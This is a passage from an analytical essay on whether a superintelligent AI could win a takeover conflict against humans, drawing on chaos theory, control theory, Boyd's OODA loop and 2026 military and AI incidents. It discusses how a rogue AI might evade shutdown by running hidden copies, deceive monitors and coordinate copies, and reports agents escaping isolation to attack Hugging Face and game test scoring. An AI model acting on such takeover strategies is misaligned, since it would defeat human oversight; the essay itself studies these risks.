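The pessimists' case depends on AI having a large advantage over humans in ability or, if Karnofsky is right, in numbers. MIRI argues that a large gap in ability is plausible by citing the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. When MIRI's essay, *The Problem*, appeared on LessWrong, one critic replied that Go was unusual, and that AI had taken much longer to go from competent to superhuman in chess, mathematics and programming. A defender of the essay agreed that the disputed passage was exaggerated. AI has since advanced extremely fast in mathematics, which makes a large gap more plausible but doesn't show how large it would be in war or politics. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that the classic arguments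 depend heavily on AIs being able to take over very easily and in many different ways. An AI with a smaller advantage would have to weigh the attempt against the risk of failing.

The AI also needs enough time to gather what it needs before people stop it. The same critic estimated that three years with AIs of roughly human ability, before any clearly superhuman ones, would make a takeover about a third as likely, since people could use those AIs to prepare. The essay's defenders doubted that lessons from weaker systems would carry over to the first one strong enough to win. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but notes that revolutions can turn from quiet to open fighting very quickly. Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien say that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and that the company did not give even a partial public account until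 the end of July. People did find out, but a more capable adversary might have done a great deal in those months.

Finally, the AI needs resources. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* illustrates why with an experiment in which the blogger titotal played Stockfish, which started without its queen and so had 30 points of material to titotal's 39. titotal planned to protect every piece, avoid anything clever and trade whenever possible. If both sides trade off their bishops and knights, the totals fall to 18 and 27, and titotal's lead grows from 30% to 50%. Stockfish still tricked titotal out of pawns and sometimes whole pieces, but it lost because it never had enough material left to recover.

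An AI that starts out on other people's computers may be at a much greater disadvantage than a chess player without a queen. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with sole control of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but they also think rival states could fairly easily sabotage a project to build it, through cyberattacks or strikes on its data centres. A rogue AI would be similarly vulnerable for as long as it depended on data centres that people could find and were willing to destroy.

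## Predicting a conflict or steering it by feedback

Chaos could be the limit that the strong version of the optimists' case depends on, because tiny differences in a chaotic system's starting state grow exponentially. Pessimists reply that a superintelligence could often steer events it can't predict. A driver doesn't need to forecast every gust of wind, because she can see the car drifting and turn the wheel. Engineers call this feedback control, which means repeatedly measuring a system and correcting it without predicting its whole course.

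### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, illustrates the limit with a simplified game of pinball. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the player wants to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm. The rules are so simple that one can trace the ball's path with a straightedge and compass.

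Suppose two balls approach a disk of radius R on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at points that differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this angle, so the balls leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R. After crossing the gap L to the next disk, they are at least 2dL/R apart. With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least five.

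An atom is roughly 10^-10 metres across. Twelve bounces multiply an error of that size by 5^12, or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the next disk in the centre might miss it. The player can't start with a much smaller error, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more certain. Heninger grants that a superintelligence with better cameras and machining might out-predict people after eight bounces. But making the starting position five times as precise extends the prediction by only one bounce, and after about 12 bounces the superintelligence, like people, can only guess.

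Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, conclude that chaotic systems generally offer diminishing returns to intelligence. Their conclusion leaves room for some predictions. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a given day next spring can still give the average rainfall for that month. In some chaotic systems, though, the averages also shift unpredictably.

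The limit is often hard to locate. Heninger and Johnson write that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, and meteorologists have long put the theoretical limit at roughly two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week figure in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather that actually followed. Across 732 start times in 2020, this cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of longer forecasts, some skill lasted for 33 days.

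Calculating the adjustments requires already knowing the weather that the model is supposed to forecast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to a second model, the error fell by at most 21%, so much of the original gain probably came from cancelling GraphCast's own mistakes. Their result suggests that large-scale weather may be predictable for longer than people thought, but no one knows yet whether such starting conditions can be found in time to use them.

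### From pinballs to people

Conflicts depend on people, and Heninger thinks chaos limits predictions about them too. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, typically with errors that grow substantially in under a second. Even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would soon stop matching the original in whatever the brain's chaotic parts control. An AI could not then perfect a manipulative message by testing thousands of versions on a simulated victim. It would have to use rules of thumb, as human persuaders do, and its rules might not be much better than theirs.

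This is a good objection to stories in which an AI causes a disaster by saying one odd sentence to its keeper and setting off a long, exactly calculated chain of events. It is a weaker objection to the idea that an AI could use ordinary persuasion. AI Impacts concedes that much human behaviour is predictable, and fraudsters deceive people without simulating their brains. An AI that approached thousands of people would need to know only roughly what share of them would agree.

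The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, apply a similar argument to strategy. They expect superior information processing to help a great deal with tasks such as engineering, whose results people can soon check, and much less with plans that take years and involve many people. Beyond some horizon, they argue, no forecast is better than a simple rule of thumb. They therefore doubt that an AI with long-term plans would have a large advantage over humans who use AI systems for short-term work. Their argument is about how much friction an AI would face relative to its human opponents, so it is more relevant to a takeover than a proof that some friction remains.

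Barak and Edelman's evidence comes from tests that the Swedish army gave its recruits. Men who later became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 above, and members of parliament about 0.7, though both groups earned more than the doctors. If quick information processing were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the average.

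Heninger finds the argument suggestive but doesn't accept the conclusion. Working out good rules of thumb for a chaotic system is difficult, so long-range decisions may require just as much skill as short-range ones, even though each extra unit of intelligence brings less benefit. Companies may also trade some intelligence for charisma when they choose a chief executive, which would produce the same Swedish scores. On this view, the data suggest that a superintelligence's advantage would be smaller than people might expect, but not that it would be close to zero.

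The Swedish figures pose another difficulty for Barak and Edelman. Among chief executives, the average score rises from 5.8 at the smallest companies to 6.2 at medium-sized ones and 6.7 at the largest, where decisions presumably affect the most people over the longest time. This is the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence mattered less as the stakes grew, though it may reflect how people get promoted more than how well they plan. All these scores come from humans, so they can't show what happens far above the human range.

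Narayanan and Kapoor think that good human teams are already near the ceiling in political forecasting. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, points out that humans aren't necessarily close to a ceiling just because one exists. Contests between AI systems and expert forecasters can help settle how close humans are, but not how well an AI would do in a conflict, because entrants only watch events, while a party to a conflict can change them.

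### Does the argument prove too much?

Humans can't predict weather, markets or one another very far ahead, yet they have built cities and won wars. So Heninger's inference that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently doesn't hold for planning in general. If chaos were enough to stop a superintelligence from reaching its goals, it should have stopped people from reaching theirs.

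Heninger acknowledges that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals repeatedly catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. They score most of their points where the ball's motion is predictable and avoid the places where it is chaotic. Critics of the pinball argument say this concedes the main point, because we can infer almost nothing about how high a player can score from a limit on how many bounces anyone can predict. A player who cared only about winning might also ignore the rules and drag the ball around with a magnet. In the LessWrong discussion *superintelligence is not omniscience*, one participant says a good planner would choose plans that do not rely on predicting what is unpredictable.

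The critics are right that professional pinball players can avoid most of the chaos, but they can do so because the machine was built with a ramp. A similar path to power may or may not exist for an AI. The success of human civilisation is weak evidence that it does, because humanity's achievements came from a great many attempts, most of which failed without ruining the rest. On the other side, a reader of Barak and Edelman's essay argues that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that works. To rule this out, optimists would have to show that every possible strategy depends on something the AI could neither predict nor control.

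### Bits per bounce

Control theory quantifies the difference between predicting a system and steering it. According to the data-rate theorem, if any error in a system grows by a fixed factor at every step, a controller can keep the error within bounds only if it receives, on average, at least log2 of that factor in bits per step. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the theorem applied exactly to pinball, where errors grow by a factor of 5 at each bounce, the controller would need at least log2 5, or about 2.3, bits per bounce.

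Suppose the controller knows only that the ball is somewhere within a certain strip. The next bounce stretches the strip to five times its width. If the controller first learns which sixth of the strip contains the ball, and corrects for it, the new strip will be five-sixths as wide as the old one. If it learns only which quarter contains the ball, the new strip will be a quarter wider than the old one, and will keep widening with each bounce.

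Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, prove that a controller receiving one of a fixed set of messages at each step needs at least six possible messages to stabilize a system with a growth factor of 5, and that six are enough. Six are still enough if each step adds an error of at most B, in which case the uncertainty settles at B/(1 − 5/6), or 6B. An unusually large shock can push the system outside the range the controller covers. Their controller then stops correcting and searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the system again.

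Predicting 100 bounces from the start requires a starting error 5^100 times smaller than the final error, which takes about 232 bits of precision. The player would have to place the ball to within a distance more than 10^61 times smaller than an atom. A controller that corrected the ball after every bounce would use about as much information in total, but it would receive it a little at a time, and each measurement could be crude.

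These sums are only a rough guide to pinball, because this form of the theorem covers linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that in nonlinear systems, holding a system at one point, keeping it inside a region and stabilising it from any starting state are fundamentally different problems. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) notes that the rate at which errors grow is not automatically the threshold for controlling a nonlinear system. Nobody knows how fast errors grow in a war, or whether they grow at a single rate.

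The theorem usually favours the pessimists, since 2.3 bits is far less than 232, but it also supports the optimists by setting a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same threshold applies when the bottleneck is a poor sensor rather than a slow communication line, which is closer to the fog of war. If the sensors supply less information than the threshold, no method of analysing their readings can keep the system under control. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) makes the related point about prediction that an AI might improve its algorithms but can't get new data about the world by rewriting itself.

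### What steering requires

Besides information, a controller needs an actuator, meaning some way to push the system, and the push must be strong enough. Suppose an error grows fivefold with each bounce and the controller can move the ball by at most 1 cm per bounce. An error of a quarter of a centimetre grows to 1.25 cm, and the controller can just bring it back to where it was. A larger error keeps growing even if the controller corrects it by the full 1 cm each time. Kostina and colleagues avoid this problem by putting no limit on the size of the correction.

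The correction must also come soon enough. A camera that locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre is good enough if the controller acts at once. After three bounces that error has grown to 1.25 cm, and after four it exceeds 6 cm, which makes the measurement useless. Faster thinking might shorten such delays, but how much is a separate question, since sensors and actuators take time too.

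In Heninger's game, the player can see the ball among the disks but can't touch it until it comes back to the flippers, so feedback is useless during that time. Pinball therefore supports both sides. Skilled players don't need to predict the ball as long as they can keep it near the flippers, but even a superintelligence couldn't steer a ball that was already among the disks unless it had another way to move it, such as a magnet.

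### Steering simulated weather

Chaos may even help a controller that can push the system, because small pushes grow just as small errors do. Physicists began to explore this "control of chaos" in the 1990s. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tested the idea on a three-variable model whose state circles within one of two wings and switches between them at unpredictable moments. Their controller had to keep the state in one wing.

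The controller received only noisy measurements of the state, taken at regular intervals, and ran three forecasts from slightly different estimates of it. If any forecast switched wings, the controller compared it with one that didn't and used the difference to choose a small push. Random pushes did not work well, but pushes chosen this way kept the state in the right wing even when they were less than 3% as large as the typical measurement error. In a follow-up, *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023), small pushes were used to avoid extreme events in another chaotic model that the controller could only partly observe.

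Steering still required forecasting. Miyoshi and Sun controlled the model more effectively when they forecast further ahead. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) reports that a different method worked with shorter forecasts but needed larger pushes. A weak AI that can push only gently therefore has to look further ahead, where chaos makes its forecasts least reliable. An AI that controls an army or a large part of the economy could wait for trouble to appear and then push hard.

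Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, moved from toy models to a realistic simulation of a tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, their controller ran 100 one-hour forecasts, then removed water vapour from the air near the sea surface where the forecasts suggested this would weaken the storm most. The storm weakened in five of the six versions of the experiment. In the sixth, which restricted the controller to the fewest places, the amounts removed were too small to work. Because the controller moved the intervention as the storm developed, it might need to treat less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, compared with around 100,000 in an earlier study of cooling the ocean.

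Controlling a real storm this way would be harder. The simulated controller had measurements from a dense grid throughout the storm, and its interventions amounted to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by roughly 25–50%. Sawada and colleagues don't claim to have a practical way of doing that. Project STORMFURY, which tried to weaken real cyclones by seeding clouds between 1962 and 1981, never confirmed a robust effect. These experiments show that unpredictability doesn't, in principle, prevent control. The remaining practical difficulties are mostly in observing the system and applying enough force to it. More intelligence might help to design better sensors and tools, but somebody would still have to build and deploy them.

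### Steering against an opponent

Some parts of a takeover attempt would suit feedback control well. An AI could monitor its own computers, bank accounts and machines closely, and replace a failed server or reorder a late part soon after the problem appeared. It would also have some freedom in choosing its goals. Miyoshi and Sun's controller kept the model in one wing without controlling where in the wing it was, and an AI might likewise aim only to keep running and keep increasing its resources. Many different courses of events would meet those goals, so the AI would not have to control most of the world's chaos.

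Public opinion and politics are harder to steer. Effects appear late, and many other causes act at the same time, so the AI might not be able to tell whether its last action had helped. Human experts have the same trouble. Sotala cites a 1992 study by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters and chess masters were among the professions that perform well, while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers were among those that perform badly. Weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right, and they face the same task again the next day. An AI could learn from far more cases than any analyst, but many of those cases would provide the same poor feedback.

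The AI is worst off when it can observe nothing in time or can no longer act. A few officials might decide in a private meeting to cut the power to a data centre. If the AI first learns of the decision when the power goes off, it has no chance to correct anything. To survive, it would have to prepare before learning of any such decision, for instance by running copies elsewhere. This requires prediction, but only the general prediction that people might try to switch it off.

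Unlike a storm, an opponent also reacts to being steered. Kostina and colleagues assume that disturbances arrive at random, whatever the controller does. But people can choose the most damaging disturbance, or act at random so that the AI has no pattern to exploit. They can also attack the control loop by cutting off the AI's sources of information, feeding it false reports, taking away its tools or slowing its access to them. As long as the AI runs on computers that other people own, its opponents may be able to do all of these things at once.

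Secrecy makes steering harder still. The cyclone controller had 72 opportunities to intervene and lost nothing by using them, but for an AI in hiding, every correction is another action that someone might notice. If it intervened less often to stay hidden, errors would have longer to grow, and correcting them would take larger and more conspicuous interventions.

Humans face the same requirements when they try to keep an AI under control. They must see what it is doing, have some means of stopping it, and act before the damage spreads. They would lose sight of what it was doing if it deceived its monitors, and they would lose a means of stopping it if it moved to computers they couldn't reach. Since neither side can predict the whole conflict, much would depend on which side first lost the ability to see what the other was doing or to respond in time.

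## Whether thinking faster wins

Pessimists expect an AI to respond in time more often than its human opponents because it would think much faster. The best-known theory of why speed matters in a fight comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist. *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (Garard, 2023) quotes notes that Boyd pencilled in the margins of *On War*. Boyd complained that Clausewitz thought only about overcoming friction on a commander's own side, and asked why the commander should not also increase the enemy's friction. Acting faster than the enemy is one way to do that.

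### Boyd's loop

Boyd described each side in a fight as repeating a four-step cycle, the OODA loop. For example, a pilot observes another aircraft turning. She orients by working out what the turn means, perhaps that the other pilot is trying to get behind her. She decides to break left, and she acts by moving the stick. Her move changes the situation, so she has to observe again.

Boyd thought orientation mattered most because it shapes the other steps. People interpret what they see through their training, culture and experience, which also affect where they look next and which responses occur to them. A well-oriented pilot can often act without stopping to decide, but one who misreads the situation can go through the loop very quickly and do the wrong thing every time. As Garard explains, Boyd thought people fighting a war had to keep taking apart and rebuilding their picture of it.

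Suppose a defending army needs six hours for each cycle and the attackers need two. At noon the defenders see a column on a road and send troops to block it. By the time the troops arrive at six o'clock, the attackers have completed three cycles and the column is somewhere else, so an order that made sense at noon is obsolete. The defenders' next order will probably be worse, because they have to make sense of several moves they never saw. Boyd wanted the enemy's picture to drift as far as possible from reality, though not so far that the enemy noticed and started again.

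An AI that thought 1,000 times faster than people could do about eleven months' worth of thinking in an eight-hour working day. Pessimists infer that it could act many times for every human decision, but that would require the whole decision loop to speed up, and thinking is only part of it.

### How much of the cycle is thinking

Let c be the fraction of a cycle that a side spends thinking, and suppose its thinking becomes s times faster. The rest of the cycle, 1 − c, goes on waiting for reports, moving things and seeing what happens, and takes as long as before. The thinking now takes c/s of the original cycle time, so the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

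1/((1 − c) + c/s).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, and use it to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

Suppose an operation has a 72-hour cycle, and 24 of those hours are spent thinking. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in less than a minute and a half, but the cycle would still take just over 48 hours. Even an infinitely fast thinker would complete it only 1.5 times as fast. In some computer operations, thinking might take up 95% of the cycle, and faster thinking could then make the cycle at most 20 times as fast. Thinking ten times faster would speed it up by a factor of 6.9, and thinking 1,000 times faster by a factor of 19.6, which would cut a ten-hour cycle to about half an hour.

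The same AI could therefore have an enormous lead in a fight over computer networks and a modest one in a fight over territory or factories. Thinking faster could double the tempo of an operation only if thinking had taken up at least half of the cycle.

Pessimists can reply that the formula includes the number of cycles but not the quality of the decisions. While the AI waited 48 hours for trucks to arrive, it could do five and a half years' worth of thinking and prepare for almost any problem it could imagine. It could also run several operations at once, or prefer plans that need little physical movement. These are real advantages, but the AI couldn't find out what had happened to the trucks just by thinking. Running more operations would also take more resources and give people more to notice.

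The formula applies to the defenders too. If officials need three days of meetings to approve shutting down a data centre, and staff need five minutes to shut it down, almost the entire cycle is thinking. The officials could save most of those three days, without having to think as fast as an AI, by agreeing beforehand who may give the order and on what evidence.

### Two moves to one

Past campaigns suggest roughly how large a lead in tempo has to be to win. Watts compares Germany's invasion of France and the Low Countries in 1940 with the ground war against Iraq in 1991. The Germans sent their main force through the Ardennes, which the Allies thought impassable. On the morning of 13 May, hours before German tanks crossed the Meuse at Sedan, French commanders still expected the main attack farther north, in central Belgium. Watts judges that by 15 May the Germans were like a chess player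 making two moves for every one by the Allies.

The Iraqis were at least as far behind. During 39 days of bombing, they apparently had no idea that the coalition was moving two army corps hundreds of miles west for its main attack. Watts thinks it was as if the coalition made two moves, or possibly more, for each Iraqi move, and the Iraqis could see its pieces only when they struck.

This supports the pessimists, because it suggests that an AI may need to act only twice as fast as people to rout them, rather than thousands of times faster. But the chess comparison is Watts's impression of two campaigns, not a measurement. The Germans also gained their lead less by thinking faster than by attacking where the French weren't looking and taking risks. The tank commander Heinz Guderian pressed on with less than two-thirds of his forces and left his flanks exposed. Even then, some 338,000 Allied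 troops escaped from Dunkirk.

### Seeing the enemy first

Air combat should suit Boyd's theory particularly well, since the fights are short and the aircraft respond at once. Watts's evidence shows that pilots usually lose because they don't know what is going on around them. Erich Hartmann, the German pilot who shot down 352 aircraft in the Second World War, believed that 80% of his victims didn't know he was there before he fired. A study of 112 air battles over Vietnam between December 1971 and January 1973 found that 81% of the crews shot down, on both sides, either didn't know they were under attack or found out too late to defend themselves.

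Faster thinking would not have helped a pilot who had no idea that anyone was behind him. More than a fifth of those shot down noticed the attacker just before they were hit, and faster thinking might have helped some of them. The figures therefore support Boyd's emphasis on orientation more than an emphasis on speed of thought.

Later tests support this. In exercises in the late 1970s, an analyst found that interactions between pilots affected the results five times as much as factors such as the ratio of forces. In one practice fight, all eight aircraft were "shot down" in under two minutes, so speed helped none of the pilots. In simulator trials in the early 1980s, one side had new missiles that could hit targets beyond visual range, but awareness of the situation was still the most important factor in who won.

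Technology can improve that awareness a great deal. When American F-15s received a system that displayed friendly and hostile aircraft and the targets other pilots had chosen, they beat similar F-15s without it by at least four to one, although their pilots thought no faster than before. An AI with access to many sensors might gain even more by combining their information. Watts expects such a lead to shrink once both sides have the equipment, because the contest then depends again on who uses it better. The remaining difference would be small between two groups of humans, but it might be large between humans and an AI.

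### Plans in seconds

The US Air Force has tested how much time AI can save in planning an attack. In an experiment called DASH-2, AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was 400 times faster per plan. But if the whole cycle of planning, flying to the target, striking it and checking the damage took two hours with human planners, saving nearly 16 minutes would make it only about 15% faster.

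Not all of the plans would have worked, either. Major General Robert Claude said the mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. If an officer needed two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take longer than the human staff had spent writing theirs. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), the Air Force's own account, says the software was about as accurate as people. Both descriptions may be right, since people also make plans that don't work.

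In the next experiment, the software was better as well as faster. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI systems planned in less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable. The Air Force was reporting on its own programme, and the simulation could not fully include the weather, so staff announced delays and closed airfields by hand. Still, the results make it hard to argue that faster planning must be worse.

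The experiments also suggest a benefit that the formula leaves out. Colonel John Ohlund, who helped lead them, said that commanders could explore many plans, carry out only some, and keep the others open as the situation developed. The range of workable options is the second of Watts's two rough indicators of friction, so an AI that barely shortened the cycle might still suffer less friction because it had more options.

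### Acting quickly on bad information

Only useful decision cycles count toward tempo, and a side can make decisions faster than it learns from them. Suppose an AI makes a decision every second in an operation whose effects take six hours to appear. It will have made 21,600 decisions before it finds out whether the first one was right. Waiting for the results might be a good way to handle this, but the AI would give up much of its speed.

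This year's war on Iran shows the danger of acting fast on old information. American forces used Maven, an intelligence and targeting system from Palantir. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. On the first day of the war, 28 February, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A Bloomberg investigation found that more than 150 people had died, at least 123 of them children (summarised in Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*).

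Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review blamed outdated intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays more details from American reporting. The US military had listed the school site as a military facility years before. By 2018, commercial satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at the command running the operation expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

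How much the software was to blame is still disputed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site as a target, and retired general David Petraeus's view that a human made the final decision. Both could be true, because a person can approve a recommendation without checking it. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but had not released its findings by late November.

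The pace of the strikes left time to check the targets. In 24 hours, 42 analysts working without a break could have spent an hour on each of 1,000 targets, and an hour with recent satellite pictures might well have saved the school. The military had the correct information, but it did not reach the people choosing the targets. Pessimists can fairly answer that an AI with access to both systems might have found the 2019 record in moments. Without that access, a faster-thinking AI would only have made the same mistake sooner.

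Another incident from the same war shows how an AI error can reach a military operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a report claimed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the report came about. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other. Aircraft were already in the air when officials re-examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

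Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the incident could have led to human extinction, which goes well beyond the evidence. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the report "almost started a war", and nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding. The accounts do establish that a chatbot's mistake set armed forces in motion before anyone caught it. They also suggest that the slow part of the cycle can be useful, since officials looked again while the boarding was being prepared. If the planned response had been a cyberattack, it might have been over before they looked again.

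An AI at war with humanity could make the same kind of mistake, and would be less likely to catch it if it acted without pauses. Its opponents would run the same risk if they automated their own forces to keep up. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre asks how people would control escalation or end a war fought at superhuman speed, and says that nobody has a good answer.

### Refusing to react

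Boyd's theory works best against an opponent who feels obliged to answer every move. Defenders can sometimes do better by ignoring most of them. Petrov did so in 1983 with a false missile warning, which a faster response would only have made more dangerous. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, Soviet doctrine probably called for immediate retaliation, but he reasoned that a real American attack would almost certainly have been much larger.

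The dispersed armies that Weisiger describes also avoid matching a faster attacker move for move. People facing an AI might do something similar by keeping vital systems offline and cutting the power at an agreed sign of trouble. The AI might make 20 moves before the power went out, but it would still stop running if all of its copies were in the building that lost power.

Waiting is much riskier when each of the attacker's moves makes the next one easier. Ignoring the German tanks driving towards the Channel in May 1940 would not have saved the Allies. An AI that was copying itself onto other computers would likewise gain from every hour that people waited, so they would have to recognise what it was doing before they could tell whether it was safe to wait.

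## Whether identical AI copies avoid the friction of human armies

An AI that copied itself onto thousands of computers would gain workers, but it would have to run them as an organisation. Human organisations lose a great deal of effort to internal problems. Their members have different goals and slant their reports to serve them. Messages travel slowly, some people are far less able than others, and frightened people hesitate or run away. Much of what people learn on the job never reaches others who need it. If copies of one model avoided these problems, the huge numbers of them in Karnofsky's argument would translate almost directly into power, but otherwise they might get in one another's way like the men in Clausewitz's battalion.

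### The case for copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, made an early case that copies of emulations, software that reproduces the working of a human brain, would cooperate far better than people. He expected competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies that would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A government could test one emulation exhaustively, save it, and copy it billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. After a short time, it would replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state, before experience could change the old copy's loyalties.

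Shulman imagines a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. A superorganism might accept that loss because it could soon replace the dead copies, whereas people who cared about their own survival would not. He applied the argument to intelligent software in general in a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

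*What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) applies the idea to companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sees filtered reports and can't personally oversee 200,000 employees. Patel imagines an AI Pichai that fills every management job with copies of itself and absorbs what they learn. He thinks such a firm would have no principal-agent problem, which arises when people hired to serve an employer serve themselves instead. The copies could also exchange their internal states directly rather than through words, so there would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Patel is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

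In a reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that workers with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly. He also thought that constantly replacing copies with fresh ones of the original would slow innovation. Copies that stayed in their jobs would adapt to them, but there might be no easy way to merge what they had separately learned into one mind. An AI might therefore have to choose between copies that stay loyal and copies that learn. The choice hardly matters for a short operation, but a takeover that lasted months would need both loyalty and learning.

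### Early teams of AI agents

The first systematic studies of AI teams gave little support to Patel's picture. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises work by Cemri and colleagues (2025), who examined seven popular systems for running teams of agents on more than 200 tasks and found that the teams often did little better than a single agent. By one count, about 42% of the failures came from poor specification, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37% came from breakdowns between agents, such as lost information or conflicting assumptions. Most of the rest came from poor checking of the work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites later research in which single agents with the same tools often matched or beat teams at much lower cost.

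*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that these failures often resemble those of human teams and can be more common among AI agents. Cemri and colleagues doubted that better models alone would prevent the failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their warning that a flawed structure can ruin even an organisation of sophisticated individuals. The warning is fair, but people designed the structures in these studies, and the models were much weaker than today's. A superintelligence would presumably design its own organisation, and more recent agents have already started to do this.

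### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, reconstructed their actions from some 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. It found that about 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, so the incident was close to an unplanned trial of cooperation between copies.

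The agents were not trying to seize power. The makers of ExploitGym estimate that 30–40% of its tests are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given one of these were looking for another way to pass. Most of the agents that joined the attack hoped to find out how the scoring worked.

The agents organised themselves quickly. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board. One agent with an unusually large computing budget became the chief coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided up and passed on. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also developed rules for shared files. Each file had an "owner", and agents called "hold" or "veto" to stop others from interfering.

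METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. But in the period METR studied, the group never found a general way to beat the scoring, which was its main aim. METR also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### What copying removes and what it leaves

Fear is one of the frictions that copies come closest to escaping. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tests, so the others could learn from the results. A coordinator told one agent to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it chose to run the experiment. Few human officers could give that order and expect obedience. But another agent made a similar promise and then tried to put the experiment off for two hours, until a third pressed it to keep its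 word.

Copying also removes much of the unevenness in skill. An army can't replace a poor colonel with a duplicate of its best one, but an AI could run its best version in every post it had enough computing power to fill. Copies would still differ in what they had learned since they were made and in how much computing power each had left.

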